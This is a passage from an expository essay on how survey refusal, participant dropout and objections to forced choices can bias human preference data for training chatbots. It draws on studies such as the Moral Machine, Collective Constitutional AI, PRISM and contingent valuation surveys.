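| Switzerland | 151 | 5.29 | 5.54 |
| Germany | 497 | 5.57 | 5.81 |
| Netherlands | 481 | 5.00 | 5.28 |

The initial refusers felt more threatened in every country but Austria, where they felt less threatened, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Other attitudes differed less. Refusers trusted politics less in Germany and the Netherlands, with no detectable difference in the other three countries. They trusted other people less only in Germany. Interest in politics and reported voting did not differ significantly in any country, although the researchers had expected both to be lower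 among refusers.

Even the differences in perceived threat were small. The Dutch response rate was 51.8% before interviewers went back to refusers. If all the missing people had resembled the converted refusers, the survey would have underestimated average threat by only about 0.13 points. When Billiet and colleagues adjusted for known characteristics, such as age, education and religion, the difference in perceived threat was no longer significant in Germany. Some of it remained in the Netherlands, so refusal there looks non-ignorable.

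How much these figures say about people who never gave in is uncertain. Dutch interviewers went back to 88% of refusers and persuaded about 40% of those, with the help of letters, phone calls and payments of up to five euros. Swiss interviewers went back to 77% and persuaded 6%. If reluctance is a matter of degree, converted refusers resemble the firm ones, only less so. If people refuse for many unrelated reasons, a man who was cooking dinner when the interviewer called tells us little about his neighbour who despises surveys. Billiet and colleagues could not settle this with their data, and they warn that firm refusers may well be different. (Follow-up of refusers is also a way to correct for bias, which a later section takes up.)

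A survey's topic also affects who is willing to answer it. Wijnen, Vermeir and Van Kenhove (2006), in *The relationships between traits, personal values, topic involvement, and topic sensitivity*, studied people's intention to answer a postal survey about the growing influence of the extreme right. They looked at two sets of values. Conservation values favour security and tradition over openness to change, and self-enhancement values favour one's own success over other people's welfare. People who scored higher on either set felt less involved in the topic and found it more sensitive. Both went with a weaker intention to reply.

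People's values could plausibly lead them to refuse in this way, but only if they know the topic beforehand. Someone who would avoid that survey might answer one about trains. A labelling job with "assisted dying" in its title could put people off similarly. If it were called "compare two chatbot answers", the title would not put them off, but they might leave once they saw the content. However, the study measured intentions and did not observe who actually replied.

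The best-designed test of whether nonresponse skews survey results took place in university classrooms, and it found no skew. For *Nonresponse Bias in Trust Surveys* (2023), Bergh, Bjørnskov and Öhrvall gave students in Denmark and Sweden a two-part questionnaire. All the students completed the first part, which included questions about trust and political position, in class. They took the second part home, and only 48% of the Danes and 21% of the Swedes handed it in. The researchers therefore knew the attitudes of the students who did not respond, information that is missing for people who decline to label data.

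On a scale from 0 to 10, Danish students who returned the second part averaged 7.47 for trust in other people, against 7.68 for those who did not. The Swedish figures were 5.73 and 5.95. Neither difference was statistically significant. Trust in the courts and a student's place on the left–right scale did not predict who responded either.

The null result for trust is informative because the estimate is fairly precise. Each extra point of trust in other people went with a fall of 1.5 percentage points in the chance of responding, with a margin of error from a fall of about 4.5 points to a rise of about 1.5. This rules out a strong tendency for trusting students to respond more. The result is weaker evidence about the general public, since students on the same course are much alike, and many of them probably forgot the form rather than refused it. Beck and colleagues also surveyed people before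 inviting them to the emissions task, and AI researchers could easily do the same by asking people about their values before inviting them to compare pairs of chatbot answers.

Bergh and colleagues also describe earlier American studies with mixed results. In one comparison, 35% of respondents to a standard survey said that most people can be trusted. The figure was 31% in a version with more effort to reach people, and 28% among the hardest to reach. An earlier comparison of the same kind found an average difference of only about two percentage points across 91 measures.

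Overall, the survey evidence weakly suggests that people who decline are somewhat less trusting of institutions and more wary of outsiders, with many exceptions. This finding applies only partly to labelling. Most of these people refused an unpaid interview or questionnaire, often requested by a stranger at the door, whereas a crowdworker turns down one paid job among many and may do so because another pays better.

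### Recruiting the public to write rules for a chatbot

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a well-known attempt to give the public a say in how a chatbot behaves, shows how recruitment can lose people at several stages. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, from the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI should follow. The team turned the responses into a "constitution", a list of written principles, and trained a model to choose between possible answers by applying it. Participants voted on general principles instead of comparing answers, but people who didn't take part still had no say in the principles used to compare them.

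The survey company PureSpectrum supplied 1,002 adults who matched the US population on age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not allow matching on race. Before inviting anyone, the team asked people which topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and which they had read news about in the past four months. It invited only those who chose generative AI both times. The team added this screen because pilots without it had produced more spam and other poor data.

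Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screen was much harder to pass, because many people who have heard of ChatGPT have not both read about it and discussed it recently. Matching on age and income does not fix this, since a sample can include the right number of older people and still include only those who follow AI news. For communities with little exposure to AI, the team recommends more teaching about the technology and more time for discussion.

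The screen probably removed people who were uninterested in AI more than people who opposed it. An illustrator who thinks image generators are theft may read and talk about AI constantly, and would pass. They could still decline after reading in the site's instructions that AI researchers were running the process to produce rules for training an AI chatbot. Being open about this is right, but it gives people who object to AI a reason to leave.

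The team's voting method was meant to protect minorities from being outvoted, but it can't protect a group whose members mostly decline to take part. Participants could agree, disagree or pass on statements that others had written, and software sorted them into two groups by their voting patterns. Each statement's score was the probability of agreement in one group multiplied by the probability in the other, so a statement that either group strongly disliked would score badly. A statement with 90% agreement in both groups scores 0.81, which clears the effective cut-off of 0.723. If there had been a third group in which only half agreed, the score would have dropped to 0.405. But the software can detect a group only if enough of its members take part. If most of the third group declines the invitation, the statement keeps its 0.81 and appears to have support across the whole public.

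## People who start and then drop out

Dropout is easier to study than declining to take part because people who leave have usually answered some questions first. Researchers can check directly whether they differed from people who stayed by comparing the two groups' early answers. Bergh and colleagues could make this comparison for people who ignored a questionnaire only because the students in their study had already filled in another part of it in class.

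The early answers still leave gaps, because they come only from people who agreed to start, and they end where each person stopped. The student who closed the assisted-dying job at the sixth pair recorded five choices, but none on the pair that upset her.

### Values and dropout in a German survey

*Personal Values Strongly Predict Study Dropout* (Beller and Geyer, 2021) used data from the German Ageing Survey, which draws a random national sample of people over 40. In 2008, 4,442 participants read 21 short descriptions of people, such as someone who wants to be rich, and rated how much they resembled each one. The researchers used these ratings to score each participant on ten values. About 40% of the participants took part in none of the follow-up rounds in 2011, 2014 and 2017.

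The table shows how each value was related to leaving. The odds of leaving are the chance of leaving divided by the chance of staying, so a 40% chance means odds of 0.67. The odds ratio of 1.35 for power means each extra point on the power scale went with 35% higher odds of leaving, among people of the same age, gender, income and working status. An asterisk marks a ratio that did not differ significantly from 1.

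| Value | Each value tested alone | All ten entered together |
|---|---|---|
| Power (money, control over others) | 1.35 | 1.17 |
| Achievement (recognised success) | 1.31 | 1.22 |
| Security (safety of self, family and nation) | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Conformity (meeting others' expectations) | 1.20 | 1.04* |
| Tradition | 1.00* | 1.05* |
| Hedonism (pleasure) | 0.93 | 1.01* |
| Stimulation (new experiences) | 0.86 | 0.90 |
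| Universalism (the welfare of all people and nature) | 0.77 | 1.00* |
| Self-direction (independent thought and action) | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Benevolence (helping people close to oneself) | 0.68 | 0.80 |

With all ten values in one analysis, the effects of conformity, universalism and hedonism disappear, and the others shrink. This is partly because the values overlap, so testing each one alone counts some of the same differences twice. For example, people who rate power highly tend to rate benevolence low. The columns also use slightly different scores. For the first column, Beller and Geyer subtracted each person's average rating to allow for people who rate everything high, but for the second they used the raw ratings.

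"Strongly" overstates these results. The largest correlation between any value and dropout was 0.16 in absolute value, for self-direction, and the correlations for power and achievement were only 0.08. Someone one standard deviation above average on power would have about a 46% chance of dropping out instead of 40%. Beller and Geyer call the effects large compared with those of other stable psychological traits, but the earlier study they cite found only minor effects of personality.

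Even a weak predictor of who drops out can shift an average. By Meng's formula, if 60% of people stay and staying has a correlation of 0.16 with self-direction, the stayers' average on self-direction will be 0.13 standard deviations too high. Suppose the public is evenly split between two chatbot answers, and preferring the one that leaves more of the decision to the user has a correlation of 0.3 with self-direction. If dropout is related to this choice only through self-direction, the stayers will overstate support for that answer by about 2 percentage points.

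Some of the dropout was probably not refusal. Beller and Geyer did not separate people who refused from those who had moved away or could no longer respond. The participants' average age was 62 in 2008, and some must have fallen ill or died over the next nine years. Beller has separately reported that power, benevolence and self-direction predict mortality, so deaths might explain part of the pattern if the survey counted them as dropout.

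The results agree with those of Wijnen and colleagues, who found that people who valued security and tradition or their own success were less willing to answer a postal survey. But these results may not carry over to paid labelling. Beller and Geyer think people stay in a survey mainly as a favour to others, and suggest offering more money to keep those who value power. Labellers are already paid, so those who care about money may be more likely to stay.

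Interest in the subject also affects who stays. Thornton and Dejesus Lina (2026), in *The Politics of Survey Participation*, studied 22,112 people who were interviewed before one of ten US elections and invited to a second interview afterwards. Those who dropped out were less interested in the campaign than those who stayed (2.06 against 2.20 on a three-point scale), and more of them had not intended to vote (30% against 23%). People with extreme views were not more likely to stay, and on policy issues those who dropped out were slightly more extreme. But the measure of extremity gives the far left and the far right the same score, so it would not reveal a loss of people from only one side.

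### Dropout in labelling jobs

Labelling jobs can lose people much faster than surveys do. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), crowdworkers filled in a questionnaire and then judged whether statements were true. Of 681 workers, 355 (52%) abandoned the job, 126 failed its quality checks too often, and 200 finished. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes a later, longer task that 75% of 2,742 workers abandoned and 11% finished. Most who abandoned it left after judging one statement, perhaps because the researchers had added two questionnaires and another rating.

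Many of these people probably left because the work was too tedious for the pay, which wouldn't necessarily bias the labels much. The researchers could check this by comparing the opening questionnaire answers of those who finished with those of the 184 workers in the first task who left just after completing it.

*A Culturally-Aware Tool for Crowdworkers* (2024) compares the 55 crowdworkers who completed its study with the 22 who left. The two groups did not differ significantly in gender, region of origin or whether they preferred to do one thing at a time or several at once. But the study could easily have missed a moderate difference because only 22 people left, and those traits are weak indicators of a person's moral or political values.

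### When one version of a task loses more people

Dropout can create a difference between two experimental groups that were alike at the start. Researchers assign people to conditions at random so that the groups will be similar on average, then attribute any later difference to the conditions. That reasoning fails if one condition makes a particular kind of person more likely to quit.

Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that 30% to 50% of online participants quit some standard psychology experiments. In one of their studies, 198 people gave their position on gun control, half were told to explain it in writing, and everyone who stayed gave their position again. Nobody in the other half quit, but 36% of those told to write an explanation did, and most of them opposed gun control. The raw results therefore misleadingly suggested that explaining one's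 view makes people more favourable to gun control. Collins describes the study for general readers in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*.

Suppose each group has 100 people, evenly split on gun control. If 36 people leave the writing group and 27 of them are opponents, 41 supporters and 23 opponents remain. Support is now 64% in that group and still 50% in the other, though nobody has changed their mind.

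In another study, people who imagined applying eyeliner reported weighing about 23 pounds less than people who imagined applying aftershave, an obviously false result. Women made up 43% of those who finished the eyeliner task and 30% of those who finished the aftershave task. That gap explains the direction of the result but probably not its size. If American men weigh about 30 pounds more than women on average, the gap would account for only about 4 pounds, so chance or other differences between the groups must have contributed.

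An awkward task can also drive away the most careful participants. Joe and Leif (2020), in *Data Replicada #6*, repeated an experiment in which some people described three occasions when resources were scarce and others described three things they had done the previous week. More people quit the scarcity task. Among those who stayed, 23.4% of the scarcity group didn't follow the instructions, compared with 11.1% of the other group. The likely reason is that honest people who couldn't think of three examples left, while people willing to write anything carried on. The original researchers replied that they found no such gap in their own data. A labelling job that demands a long justification for every choice could lose conscientious people in the same way.

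Reducing dropout does not necessarily solve the problem. Zhou and Fishbach halved dropout by telling people how important it was not to quit and having them write out a promise to answer open-ended questions. Joe and Leif put a tedious vowel-counting task first, with a warning, so that people likely to quit would leave before the writing began. Far fewer people left during the experiment, but many more still quit the scarcity task than the other one.

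*A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments* (Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate, 2023) argues that people who leave an experiment before seeing their condition limit whom the results apply to, while people who leave afterwards can undermine the comparison between conditions. Lo and colleagues checked 131 articles in a journal devoted to political experiments and found that 60% never mentioned dropout.

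### Distressing and objectionable labelling

Suppose the company with the assisted-dying job wants to know whether medical detail changes people's preferences. It gives half its annotators pairs of short, general answers and the other half pairs that describe how a patient dies. Annotators with moral objections, who mostly prefer the cautious answer, are more likely to quit if they get the detailed pairs. Their departure lowers support for the cautious answer in that half, and the company wrongly concludes that detail makes people more permissive.

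This problem can also arise outside experiments. If a company puts mild and disturbing material in separate jobs, different kinds of people may end up judging each, even if it recruited both groups the same way.

*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), a hate-speech experiment, shows how one might judge whether dropout could explain a result. In the experiment, 104 Prolific workers rated ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Before rating, one group read a scenario and talked with an AI for up to five turns about their own experience of the topic. The other group went straight to the posts. The interviewed group rated the posts as more harmful (3.12 against 2.78 on a five-point scale) and called them "clearly harmful" more often (17.3% of the time against 9.5%).

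The interview may have made people notice more harm, as intended. But it also took more effort, and people who see little harm in such posts may have been more likely to drop out. For dropout alone to raise the "clearly harmful" share from 9.5% to 17.3%, the interviewed group would have had to lose about 45% of its potential ratings, all of them milder than "clearly harmful". Dropout is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though smaller losses could explain part of it.

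The evidence that harmful content distresses annotators is stronger than the evidence that it changes who remains. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) reports a survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in which nearly a third wanted warnings that name the kind of content, such as homophobia, instead of the usual general notice. A specific warning would let people decline a task before starting instead of dropping out later, but wanting one does not show that a person would label the content differently from others.

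In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), 62% of annotators said rating toxic text had harmed their well-being more than similar work without toxic text, including 30% who said "much more". New annotators got this question only after 100 ratings, so anyone who quit in distress before then never answered it.

Other teams found much less distress. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, a 2022 paper on training a chatbot with human feedback, reports that only 12 of 533 completed surveys for one task, and 13 of 209 for another, showed annotators feeling worse than after similar work. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), annotators could skip an article for personal reasons, and none did. These figures may be low because the work was tolerable, but also because people who could not tolerate it left or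 never joined.

A crowdworker quoted in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) had to leave the computer about every half hour when labelling hate speech, but could "just keep going" with other tasks. That worker came back each time, but people who quit may have different values. To test this, researchers could measure everyone's values first, randomly assign mild or disturbing material, and then compare the people who drop out of each group. They should not press distressed annotators to stay, as Zhou and Fishbach's method might. It would be safer to describe the worst material to everyone before assigning the groups. People who object can then leave before assignment, which keeps the two groups comparable but makes both less representative of the public.

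### What PRISM and CoVal disclose

Two well-documented preference datasets record dropout between stages. Of the 1,500 people who took PRISM's survey, 1,396 (93.1%) went on to the conversations with chatbots. Because the survey came first, Kirk and colleagues have the other 104 people's backgrounds, descriptions of their own values and ratings of how important various chatbot behaviours are. The paper's three case studies examine what people discuss with chatbots, which models they prefer and how the choice of sample affects people's satisfaction, but not how the people who left differed from those who stayed.

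Few enough people dropped out to limit how much their absence could skew the results. When Kirk and colleagues asked whether it matters that a chatbot reflects a person's values, the answers averaged 54 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 26. Even if the average among people who dropped out had been one standard deviation away from the average among those who stayed, losing them would have moved the overall average by less than 2 points. A comparison of the two groups on this question would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so it could reveal a large difference but not a small one.

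The loss was larger in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project that collected people's reasons for preferring one chatbot answer to another. The project recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries. For each of up to 20 prompts, participants ranked four answers, rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own. A later study tested whether the criteria predicted people's rankings of new answers. For that study, 685 of the original participants returned and 297 new people joined.

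About 30% of the original participants did not return. Hitzig and colleagues do not say how many they invited back, so some may never have had the chance. The absences affect only the later test, because the criteria came from the first round. Scores based on the criteria picked the answer people preferred a little over 60% of the time among both returning and new participants. This is mildly reassuring, because the method also worked for people who had not helped write the criteria. But the new participants were volunteers too, and the post includes no comparison of the people who returned with those who did not.

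Comparing CoVal's leavers with the participants who returned would be more informative than a similar comparison using PRISM, because CoVal's leavers had already ranked chatbot answers. An analyst could check directly whether their preferences differed, instead of inferring this from their age or general values. Each prompt had only about 17 participants on average, of whom perhaps five did not return, which is too few to compare the groups one prompt at a time. The analyst could instead classify the answers, for example by how cautious they are, and calculate how often each person ranked the more cautious one higher. The analyst would also need to know who was invited to return and, preferably, why some people stayed away.

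## People who reject the choice they are offered

Rejecting the choice is different from being indifferent or having no opinion. Suppose three annotators compare two answers about assisted dying. A religious man objects to both, a nurse thinks they are equally good, and a student has never thought about the subject and has no view. If all three have to pick an answer, each pick is recorded as a preference, and the data doesn't show who objected, who was indifferent and who had no opinion.

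If the company made one answer slightly clearer, the nurse would start to prefer it. If it gave the student some background reading, she might form a view. Neither change would satisfy the man, who objects to something both answers share.

The evidence on people who reject the choice they are offered comes mainly from surveys about self-driving cars, donated kidneys, nature conservation and health, so applying it to chatbot answers takes some inference.

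### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions that 2.3 million people made on a website about self-driving cars. Each scenario showed a car about to crash and the outcomes of staying on course and of swerving. In one scenario, staying on course would kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, and swerving would kill the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Users clicked on the outcome they preferred. The site had no button for treating everyone equally or for objecting to the question. The sample was also self-selected.

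Each scenario varied several features at once, such as the victims' ages, their number and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature shifts people's choices. For age, they calculated the probability of sparing young characters minus the probability of sparing old ones, averaged over all the other features, and got 0.49. If a crash always spares exactly one side, that means people spared the young about three times in four.

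*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the other estimates. The largest were for sparing people over pets (0.58) and more lives over fewer (0.51). The estimates for sparing people who obeyed the law and people of higher social status were both 0.35. The preferences for sparing fit people (0.16), women (0.12) and pedestrians (0.10), and for staying on course (0.06), were weaker.

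### Adding a "treat equally" answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the Moral Machine was bad at detecting a preference for equal treatment because participants could not express one. They asked 2,352 American and British adults how self-driving cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each feature, such as sex. About half had to choose between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other half could also answer that the car should treat the lives of men and women equally.

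When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% of participants chose to save women, but when equal treatment was available, 97.9% chose it. When forced to choose by age, 96.1% chose to save children. With equal treatment available, 77.3% chose it, 22.2% chose to save children and 0.5% chose to save the elderly. Even the share who chose to save more lives fell, from 99.6% to 60.0%.

If everyone who wanted equal treatment had tossed a coin when forced to choose, only about half would have saved women. The actual share was higher, so most people evidently lean towards saving women if pressed, even though they don't want a car to act on that preference. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the forced answers would not include that objection, and would score saving women almost 2 points above saving men.

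Deleting the "treat equally" answers would not fix this. On age, 98% of the people who took a side chose to save children, so the remaining data would look much like the forced-choice data and would leave out the 77% who wanted the car to ignore age.

The third answer in that study had an obvious advantage because it did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study with 843 Americans, in which the third answer said the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). The main exception among the personal features was obeying the law, where 53.1% preferred to spare the law-abiding.

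In a third study, 993 Americans chose between two cars. One car's decisions depended only on structural features, such as the number of lives at stake and whether the car would have to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features, such as age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of participants, but this was also a forced choice. Someone who wanted to spare children but ignore social status had no suitable option.

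### The reply from the Moral Machine team

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the team criticises the wording of the third option. "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds kind, but the same policy could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. In the second study, which used less flattering wording, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. The second study also used a different recruitment platform and had no British participants, which may explain some of the drop.

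Awad and colleagues also had their own unpublished data from a page that Moral Machine users could choose to see after 13 decisions. The page had nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider, for instance, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the midpoint meant treating them equally. Of the users who saw the page, more than 99% (585,531 people) moved at least one slider.

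Users' final slider positions confirmed four strong preferences: for people over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and legal over illegal crossing. For gender, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and swerving against staying on course, users most often chose equality, and the preferences originally estimated had also been weak. The results clearly differed only for social status, where users had favoured high-status people in the scenarios but chose equality on the slider.

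This is weaker evidence about objectors than the sample size suggests. The page with the sliders was optional, and the people who most disliked choosing whom to kill had reason to leave the site before they reached it. If both counts cover the same period, only about a quarter of the 2.3 million participants used the sliders.

The sliders also started from an estimate of each user's preferences, based on the 13 decisions. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that users may have been reluctant to contradict their earlier choices. Many moved the age slider towards the middle, which left a weaker but still strong preference for the young. But the starting positions did not stop users from choosing equality on social status. The midpoint had no label, so a user who left a slider there may have wanted equal treatment or may not have cared.

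Awad and colleagues also make a stronger argument, that anyone who thought age should not count could have ignored it and chosen on some other feature. If millions had done this, the estimate for age would have been close to zero. Something like this may have happened with gender. The estimate of 0.12 means that women were spared about 56% of the time, far less than the 87.7% in Bigman and Gray's forced version, where gender was the only feature people could choose on. But the argument fails for social status, where the scenarios produced a preference that users of the same website rejected on the sliders.

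Like the Moral Machine's scenarios, the chatbot answers in a pair usually differ in several ways. The religious annotator could pick the politer of the two answers about assisted dying. His click would be an honest judgement of politeness, but the developer would not learn that he rejects both answers.

The two teams disagree less than the exchange suggests. Both found that most people want to save more lives, and that the most common preference is to treat people equally regardless of gender, fitness or status. In Bigman and Gray's second study, a narrow majority also favoured the law-abiding, as the slider users did. The main remaining disagreement is about age.

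### What "equally" means

Part of that disagreement may come from the word "equally". It could mean that the car ignores who people are, that it gives everyone the same chance of survival, or that it takes turns between groups. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) proposes replacing equality with impartiality, which means only that certain facts about people must not influence the decision. Impartiality rules out choosing by gender, but the car still needs another rule to determine what it should do.

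Researchers tested three impartial rules on 102 people: staying on course, choosing at random, and alternating between the two kinds of victim. Each participant saw every rule as the third option in three dilemmas, which set a child against an elderly person, a doctor against a homeless person, and a man against a woman. Participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it was staying on course, 67% when it was choosing at random, and 61% when it was alternating.

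Results on age depend heavily on how the researchers describe the neutral answer, while results on gender hardly do.

| Neutral answer offered | Chose it on gender | Chose it on age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the lives of both groups equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide whom to save and kill without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a stated rule (stay on course, choose at random or alternate) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

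The rows come from different samples, and the last is small, so wording may not explain all of the decline. Still, the objection to choosing by gender persists in every version. On age, most people choose equality when that option is vague, but most choose to save the child once the alternative is spelled out. A developer who tried only the first wording would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the public overwhelmingly wants age ignored.

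AI researchers still use the forced answers as a standard. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a model's alignment by the distance between its nine preference estimates and those of the Moral Machine's users. By this measure, a model that matched people on eight features and ignored social status would be 0.35 away from perfect alignment. Yet most of those users seemed to want social status ignored when they had sliders.

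### Flipping a coin for a kidney

An experiment on kidney donation bears more directly on preference data, because it was designed to improve how AI systems learn people's values. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed people 15 pairs of imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of young dependants. One group of 60 had to decide which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin".

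The second group flipped a coin in 275 of its 930 answers, or 30%. The researchers then tested two common ways of handling these answers. The first deletes them, as the developers of one early system did with "cannot compare". The second counts each as half a vote for each side, which assumes the person was indifferent. Neither method reproduced the result from the group that had to choose.

| Treatment of coin flips | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the less popular patient | Share for the more popular patient |
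|---|---|---|---|
| No coin flip offered | 751 | 149 | 83.4% |
| Coin flips deleted | 581 | 74 | 88.7% |
| Coin flips split equally | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77.3% |

Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who flipped a coin would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time if forced to choose, a weaker preference than everyone else's. Deleting their answers therefore exaggerates the consensus, while splitting them evenly between the two patients understates it. Both differences were statistically significant, though the certainty may be overstated if the test treated each person's 15 answers as independent.

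The forced result may not be the right target either. It shows what people do when they have no way out, and some of them may think that nobody should choose between patients on these grounds. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that people may flip a coin because the patients seem equivalent, because each patient is better in some respect, because neither option is good enough, or because both are. They also cite research in which people facing moral decisions did not want to "play god".

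The explanation that neither option is good enough comes closest to rejecting the choice, and McElfresh and colleagues give it a formula:

$$P(\text{neither}) = \frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda} + e^{u(A)} + e^{u(B)}}$$

Here *u*(*A*) and *u*(*B*) are how much the person values each option, and *λ* is the threshold for what is acceptable. Suppose the threshold is 0. If a person values two chatbot answers at 2 and 1, the chance of choosing "neither" is 9%. If the values are −1 and −2, it rises to 67%. The gap is 1 in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would predict the same 73% preference for *A*. A "neither" option therefore also shows whether the answers are acceptable, which forced comparisons cannot show.

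Language models don't necessarily share people's reluctance to choose. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave similar dilemmas to models such as GPT-4o and found that they rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option. Additional training on a small set of human decisions made them express indecision more often, though still not quite as people do. This suggests that models can learn to decline to choose if their training data include people who did so, but it does not show that forced-choice training made them decisive.

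### Protest answers in surveys about nature

Economists have dealt with objectors for decades because they often ask people to price things that nobody sells. In a contingent valuation survey, people say how much they would pay for something like a restored wetland. Some answer zero because they don't care about wetlands or have no money to spare. Others answer zero because they object to paying, to the tax that would fund the project, or to pricing nature at all. Economists call the second kind protest answers.

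To separate the two groups, researchers usually ask everyone who answered zero why they did so. In *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia*, 353 of 645 respondents did not want to contribute to a fund for threatened birds. The researchers counted people who could not afford it (37% of the 353) or already gave to another cause (32%) as placing no value on the birds. They counted those who would not donate to any such fund (11%) as protesters.

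Researchers do not always agree on which zero answers are protests and which are true zeros. *Accounting for Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation Studies* (Rankin and Robinson, 2018) reviewed 38 studies and found no agreed rule. Most counted being unable to pay as a true zero, but one counted it as a protest. Some counted difficulty in putting a price on something as a protest, while another counted it as a true zero. In a study about adding folate to flour, the researcher recorded a true zero for people who said they were "against universal additives in principle", so someone with a moral objection can be recorded as seeing no benefit.

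Researchers often delete the protesters they identify, and they have a reasonable argument for doing so. If a woman writes zero because she thinks clean rivers are a right, it would be a mistake to treat her answer as the value she places on rivers. But deletion assumes that the remaining people can represent her. Meyerhoff, Mørkbak and Olsen (2014), in *A Meta-study Investigating the Sources of Protest Behaviour in Stated Preference Surveys*, warn that if protest depends on who people are, removing protesters can bias the sample. Rankin and Robinson conclude that protesters are unlikely to be representative of the population, although studies disagree about how they differ. Several studies found that older people and men protest more, while others found no difference or, for age, the reverse.

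Protest answers are common enough to matter. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, cite a review of 157 studies in which they made up 18% of answers on average and up to 59%. Their own survey asked 1,335 people in Germany how much extra they would pay for eggs and meat if farm animals were treated better. Unlike most such surveys, it collected reasons from people who offered money as well as from those who offered none.

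Only 8.7% of participants offered nothing and gave a protest reason, but 32.3% gave a protest reason when participants who offered money were also counted. Researchers who ask only the people who offered nothing for their reasons would miss most of these objectors. Likewise, an annotator in preference labelling who completes every comparison may still object to some of them.

Frey and Pirscher emphasise moral motives. Among protesters who offered nothing, 21% of the reasons given were that animal welfare is a moral question that money cannot regulate, and 13% were that the government should deal with it. But they defined protest broadly, including people who found the question too difficult or wanted more information (10% of reasons in the same group). These people are closer to having no opinion than to rejecting the choice.

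Psychologists call something a *protected value* if a person refuses to trade it for other goods, especially money, and call a choice that requires such a trade a *taboo trade-off*. These concepts help explain why some people reject a question they understand. To someone who thinks animals have a right to decent treatment, naming a price means conceding that the right is for sale. A better deal would not address that objection. Similarly, if two chatbot answers share an offensive premise, improving their style would not address an objection to that premise.

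Protesters did not care more about the environment than other respondents. On a scale of environmental concern from 5 to 45, people who offered nothing averaged 37.2, and everyone else averaged 38.3. But many protesters were far from indifferent. Some wrote that they would not pay for single improvements but would pay a lot for a guarantee that the animals were well treated in every respect. They had rejected the particular purchase on offer, and their answers to the original questions did not show how much they might pay for something better.

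Removing the protesters changed the results only modestly. Removing those who offered nothing raised the average extra payment by 4% to 8%, depending on the question. The average for giving pigs more space rose from €2.89 to €3.09 per kilogram of pork. Removing everyone who gave a protest reason raised the averages by 1% to 7%. Other surveys have found larger effects, including one about a Greek wetland in which keeping the protesters raised the estimate by 46%. Because removing protesters can raise or lower the estimate, developers can't correct for deleted objectors with a standard adjustment.

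These percentages probably also miss some of the people with the strongest objections. Frey and Pirscher recruited mostly through a university mailing list, and about 15% of those contacted responded. The researchers then excluded 325 vegetarians and vegans because the questions were about products they did not consume. Excluding them made sense for estimating what shoppers would pay, but a survey of public values about farming would need to include them.

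### Refusing to trade years of life

Health economists face a similar problem with the time trade-off, a method for measuring how bad an illness is. A participant might choose between ten years with a condition and a shorter life in full health. Someone who thinks seven healthy years are as good as ten with the condition values it at 0.7, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. Health systems use such values to decide which treatments to fund.

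Some participants refuse to give up any time. *Time trade-off*, a review of the method, cites an average of 57% of participants who trade nothing. A few researchers exclude them, but the review calls this inappropriate because for some people the value of life approaches infinity. If 57% of participants traded nothing, which gives a condition a value of 1, and the rest valued it at 0.7 on average, the overall average would be 0.87. Excluding the non-traders would lower it to 0.7 and make the condition look much worse. But a refusal to trade is ambiguous, like a zero in a price survey. The participant may object to trading life, or may think the condition too mild to be worth a year.

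Moral beliefs affect these answers. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* reports that in all three studies that examined the question, people who favoured euthanasia gave up more years of life. One of these studies, *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states* (Barry, Hobbins and colleagues, 2018), covered 160 people in Ireland. Those who thought a doctor should be allowed to end the life of a patient who has a painful, incurable disease and asks to die were more likely to rate some conditions as worse than being dead. People who attended religious services weekly were less likely to hold this view. The evidence on religion itself is less consistent. *Do time trade-off values fully capture attitudes* notes that researchers have linked it to both higher and lower health state values.

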